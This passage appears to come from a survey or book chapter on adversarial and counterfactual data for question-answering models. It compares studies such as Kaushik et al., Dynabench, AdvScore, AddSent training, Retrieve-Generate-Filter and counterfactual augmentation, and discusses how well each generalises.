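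All writers received $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage. Those in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model answered incorrectly, so they could double their pay.

Kaushik and colleagues then built matched training sets. If three of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, that passage contributed three questions to each set:

- The "fooled" set contains the three that fooled BERT.
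- The "written to fool" set contains three of the same five, picked at random.
- The "standard" set contains three from the group that had no model.

Each set has 11,300 training questions, and the equivalent sets for ELECTRA have about 14,600 each. Comparing the standard and written-to-fool sets shows the effect of asking people to fool a model. Comparing the written-to-fool and fooled sets shows the additional effect of keeping only questions that fooled the model, but understates it because the randomly chosen written-to-fool set also includes some questions that did.

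Questions written to fool the model were only a little harder for it than standard questions. Before any training on the new data, BERT scored 32.5% EM on the standard test questions and 29.6% on those written to fool it. ELECTRA scored 44.8% and 40.2%, respectively. All these sets cover only passages on which someone managed to fool the model, which may be one reason even the standard questions were difficult.

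### Results on fifteen test sets

The next table shows RoBERTa's EM after training on each of the three BERT sets. The first three rows are the adversarial tests by Bartolo and colleagues. The other twelve come from a 2019 shared task that tested whether reading comprehension systems generalise to new data.

| Test | Standard | Written to fool | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-made | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
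| BERT-made | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| BiDAF-made | 40.0 | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| BioASQ | 41.3 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| DuoRC | 41.1 | 36.7 | 31.4 |
| HotpotQA | 52.0 | 50.7 | 46.5 |
| NQ | 47.9 | 48.1 | 41.6 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| RACE | 29.5 | 31.6 | 28.2 |
| RelationExtraction | 72.6 | 71.0 | 67.0 |
| SearchQA | 24.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| TextbookQA | 35.6 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
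| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| Average of the last twelve | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |

On the adversarial tests, training on the fooled set beat training on the standard set by 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points. (The study's text gives the last two gains as 9.3 and 6.2, which don't match its results table.) But training on the fooled set did worse on all of the twelve other datasets except DROP, with an average loss of 5.9 points. DROP is itself partly adversarial, because its creators also collected questions with BiDAF in the loop.

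Training on questions written to fool a model lowered scores by 1.3 points on average, and keeping only those that fooled BERT lowered them by another 4.6. This restriction also brought no consistent benefit on the adversarial tests. A team that already has such questions would therefore do better to train on all of them.

Faulty questions may also be part of the reason here. One question in the fooled set, "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", needs two answers, but the model can return only one piece of text. Other workers checked about 20% of the questions, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded all of a writer's questions if at least a fifth of those checked were wrong. Many individual errors could still have got through.

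The size of the effects varied with the models. With ELECTRA in the loop, RoBERTa's average on the twelve datasets was 45.6 after standard training and 43.4 after training on the fooled set, a much smaller loss. On seven of the twelve datasets, BERT scored over ten points lower after training on the questions that had fooled it than after standard training. Training on those questions didn't reliably help BERT even on the adversarial tests. On the test made with BiDAF, it scored 25.1 after training on the fooled set and 30.1 after standard training.

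Kaushik and colleagues also added each BERT set to 23,100 existing NQ questions. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 over the twelve datasets when trained on the NQ questions alone. Adding the standard set raised the average to 47.7 and adding the written-to-fool set raised it to 47.0, but adding the fooled set lowered it to 42.2.

### How far the two studies disagree

Bartolo and colleagues concluded that models trained on adversarial questions generalise well to ordinary ones, whereas Kaushik and colleagues found that they usually do worse. Much of this difference comes from the model in the loop. Bartolo and colleagues got their most encouraging results with BiDAF, which is far weaker than either model Kaushik and colleagues used.

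The results are closer when both studies use BERT in the loop, train RoBERTa and test on SQuAD. Training on adversarial rather than ordinary data lowered EM by 9.1 points in the earlier study (from 68.6 to 59.5) and 6.4 in the later one (from 66.4 to 60.0). The earlier study's loss may be larger because its ordinary questions came from SQuAD, which gave them an advantage on that test.

The studies disagree on NQ. Adversarial data raised RoBERTa's EM by 1.9 points in the earlier study, a gain within the variation between runs, but lowered it by 6.3 points in the later one. The later study's standard questions were about NQ passages, which may have given them the advantage here. Bartolo and colleagues also tuned their models on NQ's own development questions before testing, which probably helped transfer.

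Both studies found that mixing adversarial questions with ordinary training data did little harm to performance on new questions from the same source as the ordinary data. The earlier study didn't test its mixtures on NQ or DROP, so it couldn't have detected the kind of loss that Kaushik and colleagues found on other datasets. The later study is stronger evidence about the adversarial method itself because it compares similar workers writing questions about the same passages.

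### What the writers asked about

The three BERT sets contain different kinds of questions. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the questions written to fool BERT and 50 of the questions that did fool it. Across the same three sets, questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 182 to 159, while those beginning with "what" rose from 416 to 492 to 587. Kaushik and colleagues suspect that BERT was good at dates and names, and that writers noticed and stopped asking about them. Bartolo and colleagues likewise found fewer dates, names and numbers among the answers.

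This could explain some of the losses. Questions about who did something and when are typical of open-domain question answering, and a model trained on the fooled set gets fewer of them than one trained on ordinary data.

Numerical reasoning was needed for 7 of 100 sampled standard questions, 18 of 100 written to fool BERT and 11 of 100 that did fool it. This increase fits the higher scores on DROP, which has many questions about numbers. But the difference between 7 and 11 could easily be chance, and the ELECTRA sets showed no increase (10, 9 and 8). Training on questions written to fool ELECTRA still raised RoBERTa's EM on DROP from 27.5 to 34.1, so extra numerical questions can't be the whole explanation.

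Some writers found shortcuts. One asked for the number "that is one digit less than the largest number in the passage", although the instructions ruled out questions about the text itself. Kaushik and colleagues propose giving writers an existing question to edit, which would limit such shortcuts. The edited questions would resemble a contrast set, except that a model's mistakes would influence which edits people made.

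### Trivia questions by experts

The questions in both studies come with a passage, so they test only the reader. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) studied a task closer to open-domain question answering. Players in Quizbowl, a trivia competition, get no passage. Each question is a paragraph of clues that go from hard to easy, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer.

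Members of the Quizbowl community wrote the questions. As they typed, an interface showed the system's top five guesses and highlighted the words that most influenced those guesses. One writer began a question about Brahms by naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the system answered correctly at once because Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page. The writer replaced the name with a description of Pohl's job as an archivist in Vienna, and the system's answer changed to Chopin. Later, the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" led the system back to Brahms, so the writer translated it into German, and the system answered incorrectly. Such edits preserve the answer, and the writer chooses them by watching how the system responds.

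The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. Of these, 807 targeted a search system based on word matching, and the other 406 targeted a neural network that predicts the answer from the sequence of words.

To check that the adversarial questions weren't simply harder, Wallace and colleagues read 60 of them to experienced players, along with 60 questions from a high school championship. Players answered 89.7% of the adversarial questions correctly and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the adversarial questions earlier, with 41.6% of the text still unread, compared with 28.3% for the ordinary ones. By contrast, the accuracy of a second neural network, which no writer had targeted, fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on those written against the search system.

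Questions written against the search system also fooled the neural networks, but those written against the neural network hardly affected the search system. The questions written against the search system share fewer names with earlier questions that have the same answer, and every system can use names as a cue. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the neural network was more sensitive to phrasing, which a word-matching system mostly ignores. In the attacks on SQuAD readers, AddSent's sentences likewise worked better on other models than AddAny's word strings did.

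In a live match on questions written to make the search system fail, a national-level human team beat the best Quizbowl system of the time 300–30. That Quizbowl system had beaten a comparable team 475–200 on ordinary questions.

Some of the difficulty came from unfamiliar facts rather than language or reasoning. In a sample of 100 questions, 38% reworded familiar clues and 25% needed several steps of reasoning, but 26% contained clues that were new to the systems. One of these new clues quoted a critic on the price of eggs in a Lillian Hellman play. A system that misses such a clue may lack the fact, and a better collection of documents might be enough to fix that.

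### Repeating the process in rounds

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, proposed replacing fixed tests with a continuing process. On their website, people try to fool the current model, other people check the questions that succeed, and developers use the results to train the target model for the next round. The question answering task started with the questions from *Beat the AI*, and the target for the next round was a RoBERTa model trained on those questions and SQuAD.

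*Dynabench* argues that a model's worst case matters more than its average, especially where failures are dangerous, and that a benchmark whose questions keep changing can't become saturated like an ordinary one. A model's score is the share of people's attempts to fool it that succeed. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that runs submitted models itself and also records their speed and memory use. *Dynatask* (2022) extended the platform so that other researchers could set up their own tasks.

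The error rate depends on the writers as well as the model. In a related project on whether one sentence follows from another, crowdworkers in later rounds fooled the model in fewer than one in ten attempts. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to succeed much more often. A falling error rate could therefore mean a better model, less skilled writers or writers who have run out of ideas. To tell these explanations apart, a platform could have the same people attack an old model and a new one without telling them which is which.

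The results of Kaushik and colleagues, who collected their questions through a version of the Dynabench interface, also cast doubt on the training half of the cycle. A model trained on the questions that succeeded in each round may become harder to fool in the same ways while getting worse at ordinary questions. To detect this, Dynabench would need regular tests on questions written without a model in the loop.

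### Hard for models but not for people

A low model score doesn't make a question adversarial in the intended sense, since it may be hard for everyone. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, introduced AdvScore to measure the difference. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each person or model and the properties of each question from all their answers together:

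P(correct) = σ(γ(β − θ))

Here β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ measures how strongly success on the question depends on skill. The function σ converts any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. The score for a question is

AdvScore = μ ÷ (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The margin μ is roughly the probability of a correct answer at the average skill of the better half of the people, minus the same probability for the better models. δ measures how much the probability of a correct answer varies among the most skilled people, and κ is higher for questions that separate skilled from unskilled answerers. The published definition of κ uses an integral, which simplifies to κ = 1 − exp(−γ) when γ is positive.

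Suppose a question has θ = 0 and γ = 1, the skilled people have β = 1, and the skilled models have β = 0. The people have a 73% chance of answering correctly and the models have a 50% chance, so μ is 0.23. With δ = 0.05 and κ = 0.63, AdvScore is 0.36. AdvScore would be negative if the models were more skilled than the people.

Sung and colleagues intended δ to penalise ambiguous questions. Their example is "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean the US state or the country. But they say such a question has a γ near zero, which gives everyone about a 50% chance of answering correctly. δ and the margin are then also near zero, so the question scores low because of its margin, not because of the penalty. A clear question that only the very best players can answer may have a larger δ than the ambiguous one.

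The comparison covered four datasets, including a new one called AdvQA. Trivia writers produced 399 questions for it in 2023, using an interface like the one for Quizbowl, and experts cut these to 182. One question begins by asking who is president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. People answered "Putin", but GPT-4 answered "Russia".

| Dataset | Margin (μ) | κ | δ | AdvScore |
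|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Quizbowl questions from Wallace and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (true-or-false claims) | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle (questions that combine two facts) | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

The paper's text gives the Quizbowl margin as 0.13, but only the 0.09 in the table is consistent with the final score.

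The comparison between datasets is less reliable than it appears from the figures because different groups of people answered the questions. Crowdworkers supplied the human answers for Bamboogle, while AdvQA also used expert trivia teams. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one person answered "No idea". Bamboogle's negative margin may therefore reflect what the crowdworkers knew as well as what models can do.

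### When models have moved on

Sung and colleagues recalculated AdvScore as they added newer models, from DPR in 2020 to Llama 3 70B in 2024, which shows how each question set aged. The Quizbowl questions were the most adversarial of the four sets in 2020, but their score then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. AdvQA's score fell least, but its writers were working in 2023, so the results for earlier models are retrospective. The scores describe the average of the better models in each pool, not the best one, and don't cover models released after 2024.

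The questions written to make BiDAF fail became dated even faster. In the study that introduced them, RoBERTa reached 74.1 F1 after training on all the available data, close to the human score of 78.5, so the set no longer showed much of a gap between people and models. It could still measure how well a model handles questions that the passage doesn't answer word for word, which are much more common in this set than in SQuAD.

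As with contrast sets, a failure is more informative than a pass if the questions are sound. A high score may mean only that the model avoids an earlier model's mistakes or was trained on the questions. It provides little evidence about mistakes that only the new model makes, because the question writers weren't looking for them.

To find such mistakes, people must write new questions against the current model, which takes more attempts as models improve. If one attempt in ten succeeds, 1,000 questions take 10,000 attempts. Checking also becomes more important. In the earlier example, 5% of all questions had a wrong answer attached. If a model failed only 1% of the sound questions, about 84% of its apparent failures would be the writers' errors. Unless people who can answer the questions themselves check them carefully, a test built this way would mostly measure whether a model reproduces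 those errors.

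## Training on machine-made perturbations

Editing a whole training set with a program costs far less than having people write new questions. Researchers have trained models on machine-made distractors, substituted names and slightly changed questions, all of which also serve as tests. When the edits change the correct answers, researchers call the method counterfactual data augmentation.

Adding edited examples usually makes the training set larger, and extra data often helps whatever it contains, so a fair comparison requires training the other model on an equal amount of ordinary data. The test should also use a different kind of edit from the training data.

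### Learning to ignore the last sentence

Jia and Liang tried this with AddSent, their program for adding misleading sentences to SQuAD passages. Paying crowdworkers to correct a sentence for every training example would have cost too much, so they used the program's raw output. They trained one BiDAF reader on the original examples plus the edited ones, and another on the originals alone, which gave the second reader only about half as much data. The table shows F1:

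| Test | Trained on originals | Trained on originals and AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

AddSentMod produces the same kind of sentence, but puts it at the start of the passage instead of the end and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" when the answer is a person. These changes removed most of the improvement. Jia and Liang concluded that the reader had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject AddSent's usual fake answers. The difference in data size can't explain this, since more data alone should have helped on both adversarial tests.

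In 2026, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh reported a near-complete recovery for ELECTRA. The same doubt applies to this result, because both the training and the test examples came from AddSent.

### Varying the distractor

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both cues. Their program, AddSentDiverse, puts the misleading sentence at a random place in the passage. It picks the fake answer at random from all SQuAD training answers of the right type, so a question about a city may get any of thousands of places. They tested a stronger version of BiDAF on ordinary SQuAD and on four variants of the attack (all figures are F1):

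| Training data | Ordinary | Sentence at end | Sentence at start | Random place | At start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Edited examples made up 20% of both augmented training sets, so the comparison between the last two rows is fair. The SQuAD-only set was a fifth smaller. The position of the added sentence was a more important cue than the fake answers. Moving the sentence from the end to the start lowered the AddSent-trained reader's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1.

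Wang and Bansal also trained a reader with the misleading sentence always in the middle. It scored 74.7 with the sentence at the end and 74.3 with it at the start, close to the 76.3 and 77.4 of a reader trained with random positions. Because passages vary in length, the middle is not a fixed number of sentences from either end, so the reader probably couldn't rely on position. Removing an easy cue may therefore matter more than training on every position.

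They then gave the model information about which words in the question had synonyms or antonyms in the passage, since AddSent often swaps a word for its opposite. In their figures, this raised the AddSent score by about two points with or without adversarial training, although they claim that it made the model more robust only in combination with adversarial training. The two cases differed on ordinary SQuAD, where the extra information recovered the point that the model had lost through adversarial training.

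By then, the misleading sentence caused only about a third of the remaining errors on AddSent. In almost two-thirds, the reader had already failed on the unedited passage. But all four attacks build their sentences by AddSent's rules, so the results show only that the reader no longer depends on position or a short list of fake answers. They don't show whether it can resist the near-miss passages that a retriever finds.

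### Training on substituted passages

Training on passages with substituted names can make a reader model answer from the passage instead of from what it has memorized. Longpre and colleagues started with NQ training questions, each with one passage retrieved by DPR. Whenever the passage contained the correct answer, they added a copy with another name in its place and made that name the correct answer. This made the training set 25% larger than the comparison reader's, which contained only the original data.

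The table shows EM on unedited passages and the memorisation ratio M, both in per cent, before and after the change in training. M compares how often the reader gave the old answer with how often it gave the substitute.

| Questions | M on substituted passages | EM on unedited passages |
|---|---|---|
| NQ training questions | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| NQ test, answer occurs in training | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
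| NQ test, answer does not occur in training | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

The fall in M is unsurprising because training and testing used the same kind of substitution. The EM scores are more informative because they come from unedited passages. The reader improved by 7.1 points on questions with unfamiliar answers and by 4.4 on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. Its lower score on the training questions is consistent with it having memorised fewer answers.

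However, these gains may not come from the false names. Every added passage contained its expected answer, whereas many of the original passages did not. If half of the originals did, the additions would raise the share of passages with answers to 60%. Longpre and colleagues had found that reader models memorise less when their training passages contain the answer more often. A tester could isolate the effect of substitution by adding the same number of unedited passages with answers. *Faithfulness-QA*, which also trains models on substituted names, needs the same control.

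### Retrieve-Generate-Filter

An edited open-domain question needs a true answer, which made the minimally edited questions hard to write. Paranjape and colleagues avoid this problem by finding the answer first and writing the question afterwards. They call the method Retrieve-Generate-Filter (RGF). It works as follows for the question "Who is the captain of the Richmond Football Club?", whose reference answer is Trent Cotchin:

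1. REALM, a retrieve-and-read system trained on NQ, searches Wikipedia and proposes an answer from each passage it finds. RGF discards the correct answers and keeps near misses, such as Jeff Hogg and Steve Morris.
2. A T5 language model, trained on NQ to write a question for a given passage and answer, produces 15 candidates for each near miss. Jeff Hogg leads to a question about the captain in 1994, and Steve Morris to one about the captain of the reserve team.
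3. Six T5 readers, trained with different random seeds, answer each new question from its passage. RGF keeps the question if at least five of them give the expected answer.
4. Of the remaining questions, the one that differs from the original by the fewest words joins the training data, along with its passage and answer.

The same procedure can turn a question about who wrote *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre* into one about the film. Nobody has to specify in advance that books have film versions or that clubs have reserve teams, because these distinctions come from the retriever's mistakes.

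The third step catches few errors. When Paranjape and colleagues checked samples by hand, they found faults in 29.8% of examples before this step and 25.3% after it. The step removes only about 5% of all examples, so even if all of those were faulty, the error rate would fall only to about 26%. The readers therefore seem to reject few good questions but miss most of the faulty ones. They all trained on the same data, so they may miss the same errors. One faulty question asked who played the mother in *Mister Peepers*. According to the passage, it was Ruth McDevitt, but the attached answer was Ann Sheridan, who appeared in a different series.

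Paranjape and colleagues added one RGF question for each of about 90,000 NQ questions. If 25% of the RGF questions were faulty, about one in eight examples in the combined training set would be faulty.

### Gains and losses in reading comprehension

Two other sets of 90,000 machine-made questions served as controls. One came from random Wikipedia passages and the other from the passages of the original NQ questions. The table gives the EM of a T5 reader in per cent:

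| Test | NQ only | Plus random-passage questions | Plus same-passage questions | Plus RGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 70.91 | 71.06 | 70.80 | 70.22 |
| SQuAD | 80.26 | 74.31 | 67.71 | 79.87 |
| TriviaQA | 13.67 | 12.88 | 10.83 | 15.39 |
| HotpotQA | 50.57 | 45.52 | 42.69 | 53.36 |
| BioASQ | 35.90 | 32.58 | 30.63 | 42.89 |
| Questions from *Beat the AI* | 27.00 | 23.30 | 19.40 | 28.90 |
| AmbigQA | 46.81 | 42.48 | 41.95 | 46.81 |

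RGF helped most on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, and slightly reduced accuracy on NQ and SQuAD. None of these tests uses RGF's own edits. AmbigQA's questions are the most similar to those edits, since they are more specific versions of NQ questions, but the AmbigQA score didn't change.

The two machine-made controls had as much data as RGF and similar or slightly lower error rates. They lowered the score on every test except NQ, so the benefit of RGF depends on which questions the program adds. But outperforming data that lowers scores is only weak evidence for RGF. The reader in the first column had only half as much training data, and no reader was trained on 90,000 additional questions written by people.

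Small differences in the table mean little. Most scores come from a single run, and Paranjape and colleagues estimate that F1 ordinarily varies by about half a point between runs. When they repeated the RGF experiment with an older version of their software, the BioASQ score was 44.88, two points higher. With that version, using four RGF questions per original question instead of one lowered the HotpotQA score from 53.4 to 51.8.

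A smaller experiment did compare RGF with the same amount of real data. Paranjape and colleagues adapted the whole method to biomedical text and trained the reader on different mixtures of real and machine-made BioASQ questions:

| Training questions | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 42.93 | 23.67 |
| 500 real and 500 RGF | 41.72 | 23.01 |
| 2,000 real | 45.88 | 25.80 |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 RGF | 44.64 | 26.80 |

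At each size, the mixture did about as well as real questions alone. RGF was therefore a usable substitute when real questions were scarce, but not a better source of training data. The test questions came from the same source as the real training questions, so the experiment doesn't show which mixture would generalise better to other datasets.

### Open-domain accuracy and consistency

In the open-domain experiment, REALM trained on questions and answers without supplied passages, so both its retriever and its reader could learn from the edits. All the augmented sets again had the same size, twice that of the NQ-only set. The table gives EM in per cent:

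| Test | NQ only | Plus random-passage questions | Plus RGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 37.65 | 37.45 | 39.11 |
| TriviaQA | 26.75 | 29.87 | 32.32 |
| AmbigQA | 22.43 | 24.13 | 26.98 |
| SQuAD | 14.25 | 14.55 | 16.94 |
| TREC | 31.93 | 26.89 | 33.61 |

RGF improved every score, including the one on NQ. On TriviaQA, random-passage questions produced more than half of the gain (3.1 of 5.6 points), so much of it may come from having more questions about more subjects. On NQ and SQuAD, random-passage questions made almost no difference, so RGF's gains there are better evidence that the near misses themselves helped. The near misses might teach the retriever to tell similar questions apart, which Zhang and colleagues found DPR does poorly, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

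Pairwise consistency, the share of edited questions a system gets right when it got the original right, shows how much the kind of edit matters. Paranjape and colleagues tested two kinds of RGF edit, after removing faulty examples by hand. Changing the reference means asking the same thing about something else, such as Richmond's reserve team instead of its main one. Changing the predicate means asking something else about the same thing, such as who wears number 9 for Richmond. The table gives consistency for reading comprehension in per cent:

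| Pairs | Source of the edits | NQ only | Plus RGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed reference | RGF | 64.65 | 76.17 |
| Changed predicate | RGF | 52.93 | 66.12 |
| Quoref contrast set | Experts | 44.86 | 48.94 |
| AmbigQA | Annotators | 51.72 | 55.93 |
| *Beat the AI* | Adversarial writers | 63.22 | 64.46 |

The gains were 11.5 and 13.2 points on the kind of edits RGF makes, but only 1.2 to 4.2 points on human-written questions. The paper's text gives a gain of 5 to 7 points on the human-written questions, which doesn't match its own results.

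The AmbigQA gain may also rest on very few questions. The two percentages match 30 correct out of 58 and 33 out of 59, and the other readers' scores match fractions with similar denominators. If these are the real counts, RGF added three correct answers. For open-domain question answering, AmbigQA consistency rose from 13.33% to 28.57%, which matches 4 out of 30 and 8 out of 28. The open-domain gains on RGF's own edits were 6.7 points for references and 8.6 for predicates.

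### Larger question generators

In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) replaced RGF's question writer with larger language models. They kept the search for near-miss passages, then gave the language model one worked example and asked it to write a new question and answer. They trained RoBERTa on SQuAD plus the generated examples and tested it on six other datasets. In a check of 50 examples per generator, fewer than 5% of those from LLaMA and Flan-UL2 were faulty, compared with about 20% of those from RGF.

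They argue that more varied edits improve generalisation more. The table compares how similar the new questions are to the originals, as measured by the cosine between their vectors, with the average gain in EM over a reader trained only on SQuAD:

| Generator | Similarity to original | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-3B (RGF) | 0.56 | 2.94 |
| LLaMA | 0.50 | 4.05 |
| Alpaca | 0.50 | 1.86 |
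| GPT-JT | 0.48 | 3.61 |
| GPT-NeoxT | 0.45 | 4.20 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.41 | 2.95 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.41 | 4.08 |

Every generator helped on average, but the size of the gain was only weakly related to the variety of the questions. Alpaca's questions were as varied as LLaMA's by this measure, yet produced less than half the gain. Flan-T5-XXL matched Flan-UL2 in variety but did no better than RGF, the least varied. Across all seven generators, the correlation between similarity and gain is only about −0.35.

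The small reader may also have picked up information that the generators had learned in training. Perturbations from GPT-NeoxT, whose training data included medical papers, led to the best score on BioASQ, and Sachdeva and colleagues suggest a connection. RGF's components were trained on NQ, one of the six test sets, so NQ was not new to the pipeline as a whole.

The SQuAD-only reader had less training data, and the main results include no control with an equal amount of ordinary data. The six datasets test something other than the training edits, and one consists of Jia and Liang's adversarial examples. On those examples, the largest gain in EM was from 66.6% to 68.1%, and RGF lowered it to 66.0%. Training on changed questions did little to help the reader handle misleading sentences in the passage.

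In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) tried to generate more questions like those people had written to fool a model. Their program chooses passages and possible answers, writes questions, and then removes or relabels doubtful ones. Adding these questions to the training data raised the best F1 on a human-written adversarial test by 3.7 points and improved results on nine of twelve other datasets. Crowdworkers writing new questions fooled the resulting models 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the machine-made questions.

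Those new attempts are a stronger test than a fixed set because the writers could respond to the model's answers. But the comparison model trained without the additional questions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their adversarial style from the effect of their number. The random-passage control for RGF used an adapted version of the same program, without the human-written adversarial questions, and made reading comprehension worse on most tests. The human-written questions may therefore have mattered, although the two experiments also used different training data.

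### When ordinary data gets equal space

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared edited training data with an equal amount of ordinary data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Crowdworkers, rather than a program, made the edits, changing either sentence of a pair just enough to change the correct label.

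Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on three sets:

- 1,700 original SNLI examples.
- 8,300 examples, made up of those originals and their edits.
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, sampled five times to reduce the effect of chance.

They tested the models on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with sentences from many more sources. Training on the 1,700 originals plus their counterfactual edits worked better than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on 8,300 ordinary examples.

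The edited set also had less varied language, because small edits repeat most of the original sentence. It contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

Models trained on the two large sets mostly performed similarly on tests with other kinds of edit. The exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to a sentence without changing the correct label. On this test, the model trained on edits did worse than both other models, including the one trained on only the 1,700 originals. In SNLI, words such as "no" already occur often in contradictory pairs, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened this association. People asked to make a true statement false may often add a negation.

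### How narrow edits can hide useful features

Joshi and He (2021) offered an explanation for such results in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In Paranjape and colleagues' summary, Joshi and He found that training on a narrow range of edits can make a model worse at handling other changes. For example, changing "first" to "second" in "Was Neil Armstrong the first person to walk on the Moon?" changes the answer from yes to no. If all the edits change only that word, the rest of the question appears once with "yes" and once with "no". The model can then learn that "first" matters but "the Moon" does not, even though changing "the Moon" to "Mars" would also make the answer no.

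Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this effect myopia and derive it for a simple linear classifier with two labels. E, U and R are the sizes of the weights the classifier learns for three groups of text features: useful features that the edits change (E), useful features that the edits leave unchanged (U), and misleading features that happen to correlate with a label in the training data (R).

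| Classifier | Edited useful features | Unedited useful features | Misleading features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | E | U | 0 |
| Trained on originals | E | U | R |
| Trained on originals and edits | E | 0 | 0 |

Training on the edits removes the misleading features because they appear equally often with both labels, but it removes the unedited useful features for the same reason. The cosine of the angle between each classifier's weights and the ideal ones shows which does less damage:

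originals: 1 ÷ √(1 + R² ÷ (E² + U²))

originals and edits: 1 ÷ √(1 + U² ÷ E²)

If E, U and R are all 1, the cosine falls from 0.82 for the originals to 0.71 with the edits, so the edits hurt overall. If U is 0.5, the cosine rises from 0.75 to 0.89, and the edits help. The edits are therefore most useful when they cover most of what determines the answer, which is harder to achieve in complicated tasks.

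The derivation assumes one edit for every original. With four unedited examples for each edit, the average difference in U's features between the two labels would shrink to 60% of its original size instead of disappearing. Mixing in ordinary data therefore preserves both useful and misleading features. The derivation also assumes only two labels, while question answering has far more possible answers, so the formula illustrates the risk but does not predict its size in question answering.

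*Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also reports that edited data did not always beat an equal amount of ordinary data in experiments on sentiment and language inference. To address this, the paper adds terms to the training loss instead of changing the data.

Paranjape and colleagues tested for the same problem in question answering by training on 52,000 RGF edits of a single kind. Training only on changed references raised consistency on changed predicates from 52.9% to 59.6%, and training only on changed predicates raised consistency on changed references from 64.7% to 73.3%. They concluded that, unlike in language inference, training on one kind of edit did no harm on the other. But on the expert-written Quoref contrast set, consistency fell from 44.9% to 40.5% with reference edits and 43.1% with predicate edits,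 whereas training on all kinds of RGF edit had raised it to 48.9%. So training on one kind of edit does seem to cause problems in question answering when people, rather than RGF, write the test.

### When editing is cheaper than writing

Comparing training sets of equal size may be misleading if edited questions cost less than new ones. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) instead compared training sets with equal budgets. Crowdworkers changed up to four words in questions from BoolQ, the yes/no dataset, to try to reverse the answer. Other workers then checked the answers. This produced 17,000 questions from 4,000 originals.

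Let a new question cost 1 and an edit cost r. A group of c questions, consisting of one original and its edits, then costs 1 + (c − 1)r, so the total budget for C groups is

b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C

Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edit and estimated that a new question might cost $0.60, so r, the cost of an edit relative to a new question, is about a third. A group of one new question and three edits then costs as much as two new questions. The price of 1,500 new questions would buy 750 of these groups, or 3,000 questions in total.

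At that price, training on edited questions raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about 10% on the BoolQ contrast set by Gardner and colleagues and by about 5% on yes/no questions from another dataset, MultiRC. The contrast set has the same general kind of edit as the training data, though experts wrote it. The MultiRC questions contain no such edits, but there are only 260 of them, so a gain of 5 percentage points would mean 13 more correct answers.

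The advantage mostly disappeared when edits cost as much as new questions. With 3,700 training questions in total, the number of edits per original made no difference on two of the three test sets. This agrees with the results of Huang and colleagues, and the two studies differ mainly on price. Huang and colleagues assume that a careful edit takes about as long as a new example, so paying for edits has no obvious benefit. Khashabi and colleagues found edits worthwhile up to about 60% of the price of a new question.

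They also note that their calculation assumes workers write the questions. NQ's questions came from Google searches, so a developer with similar search logs would pay only for answers, which edited questions also need.

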